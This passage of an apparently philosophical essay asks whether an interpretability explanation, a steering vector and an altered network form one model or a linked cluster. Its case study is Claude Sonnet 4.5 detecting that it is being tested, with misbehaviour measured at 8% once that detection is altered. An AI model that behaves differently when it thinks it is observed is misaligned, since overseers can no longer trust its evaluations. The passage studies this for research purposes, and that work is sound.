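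Someone might count the explanation, the vector and the altered network as one model, since together they give a prediction that none of them gives alone. The causal explanation gives no number, but without it nobody would know that the altered network's 8% was relevant to real use. The case for counting these as one model is stronger than the case for combining the addition network's weights with its trigonometric account, because those weights alone already predict everything that the two together could.

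Still, it seems more accurate to describe these as several linked models, a cluster in Levins's sense, because researchers can replace one and keep the others. They could find a better vector without changing the explanation, and a critic who suspects side effects can accept the 8% figure while rejecting the explanation. Researchers also judge the explanation and the altered network by different standards. The explanation should identify the right cause, while the altered network only has to behave as the unaltered one would.

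An account with nested mechanisms, of the kind Williams and colleagues describe, would have a stronger claim to be a single model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have to show how the network detects from a prompt that it is being tested, and how that result changes what it does next. The vector shows at most where the result is located in the network. If researchers had such an account and could calculate the rate of misbehaviour from it, one model would both predict and explain, as Gao hopes. As long as they have to run the altered network to find that rate, they are using one model to predict and another to explain.
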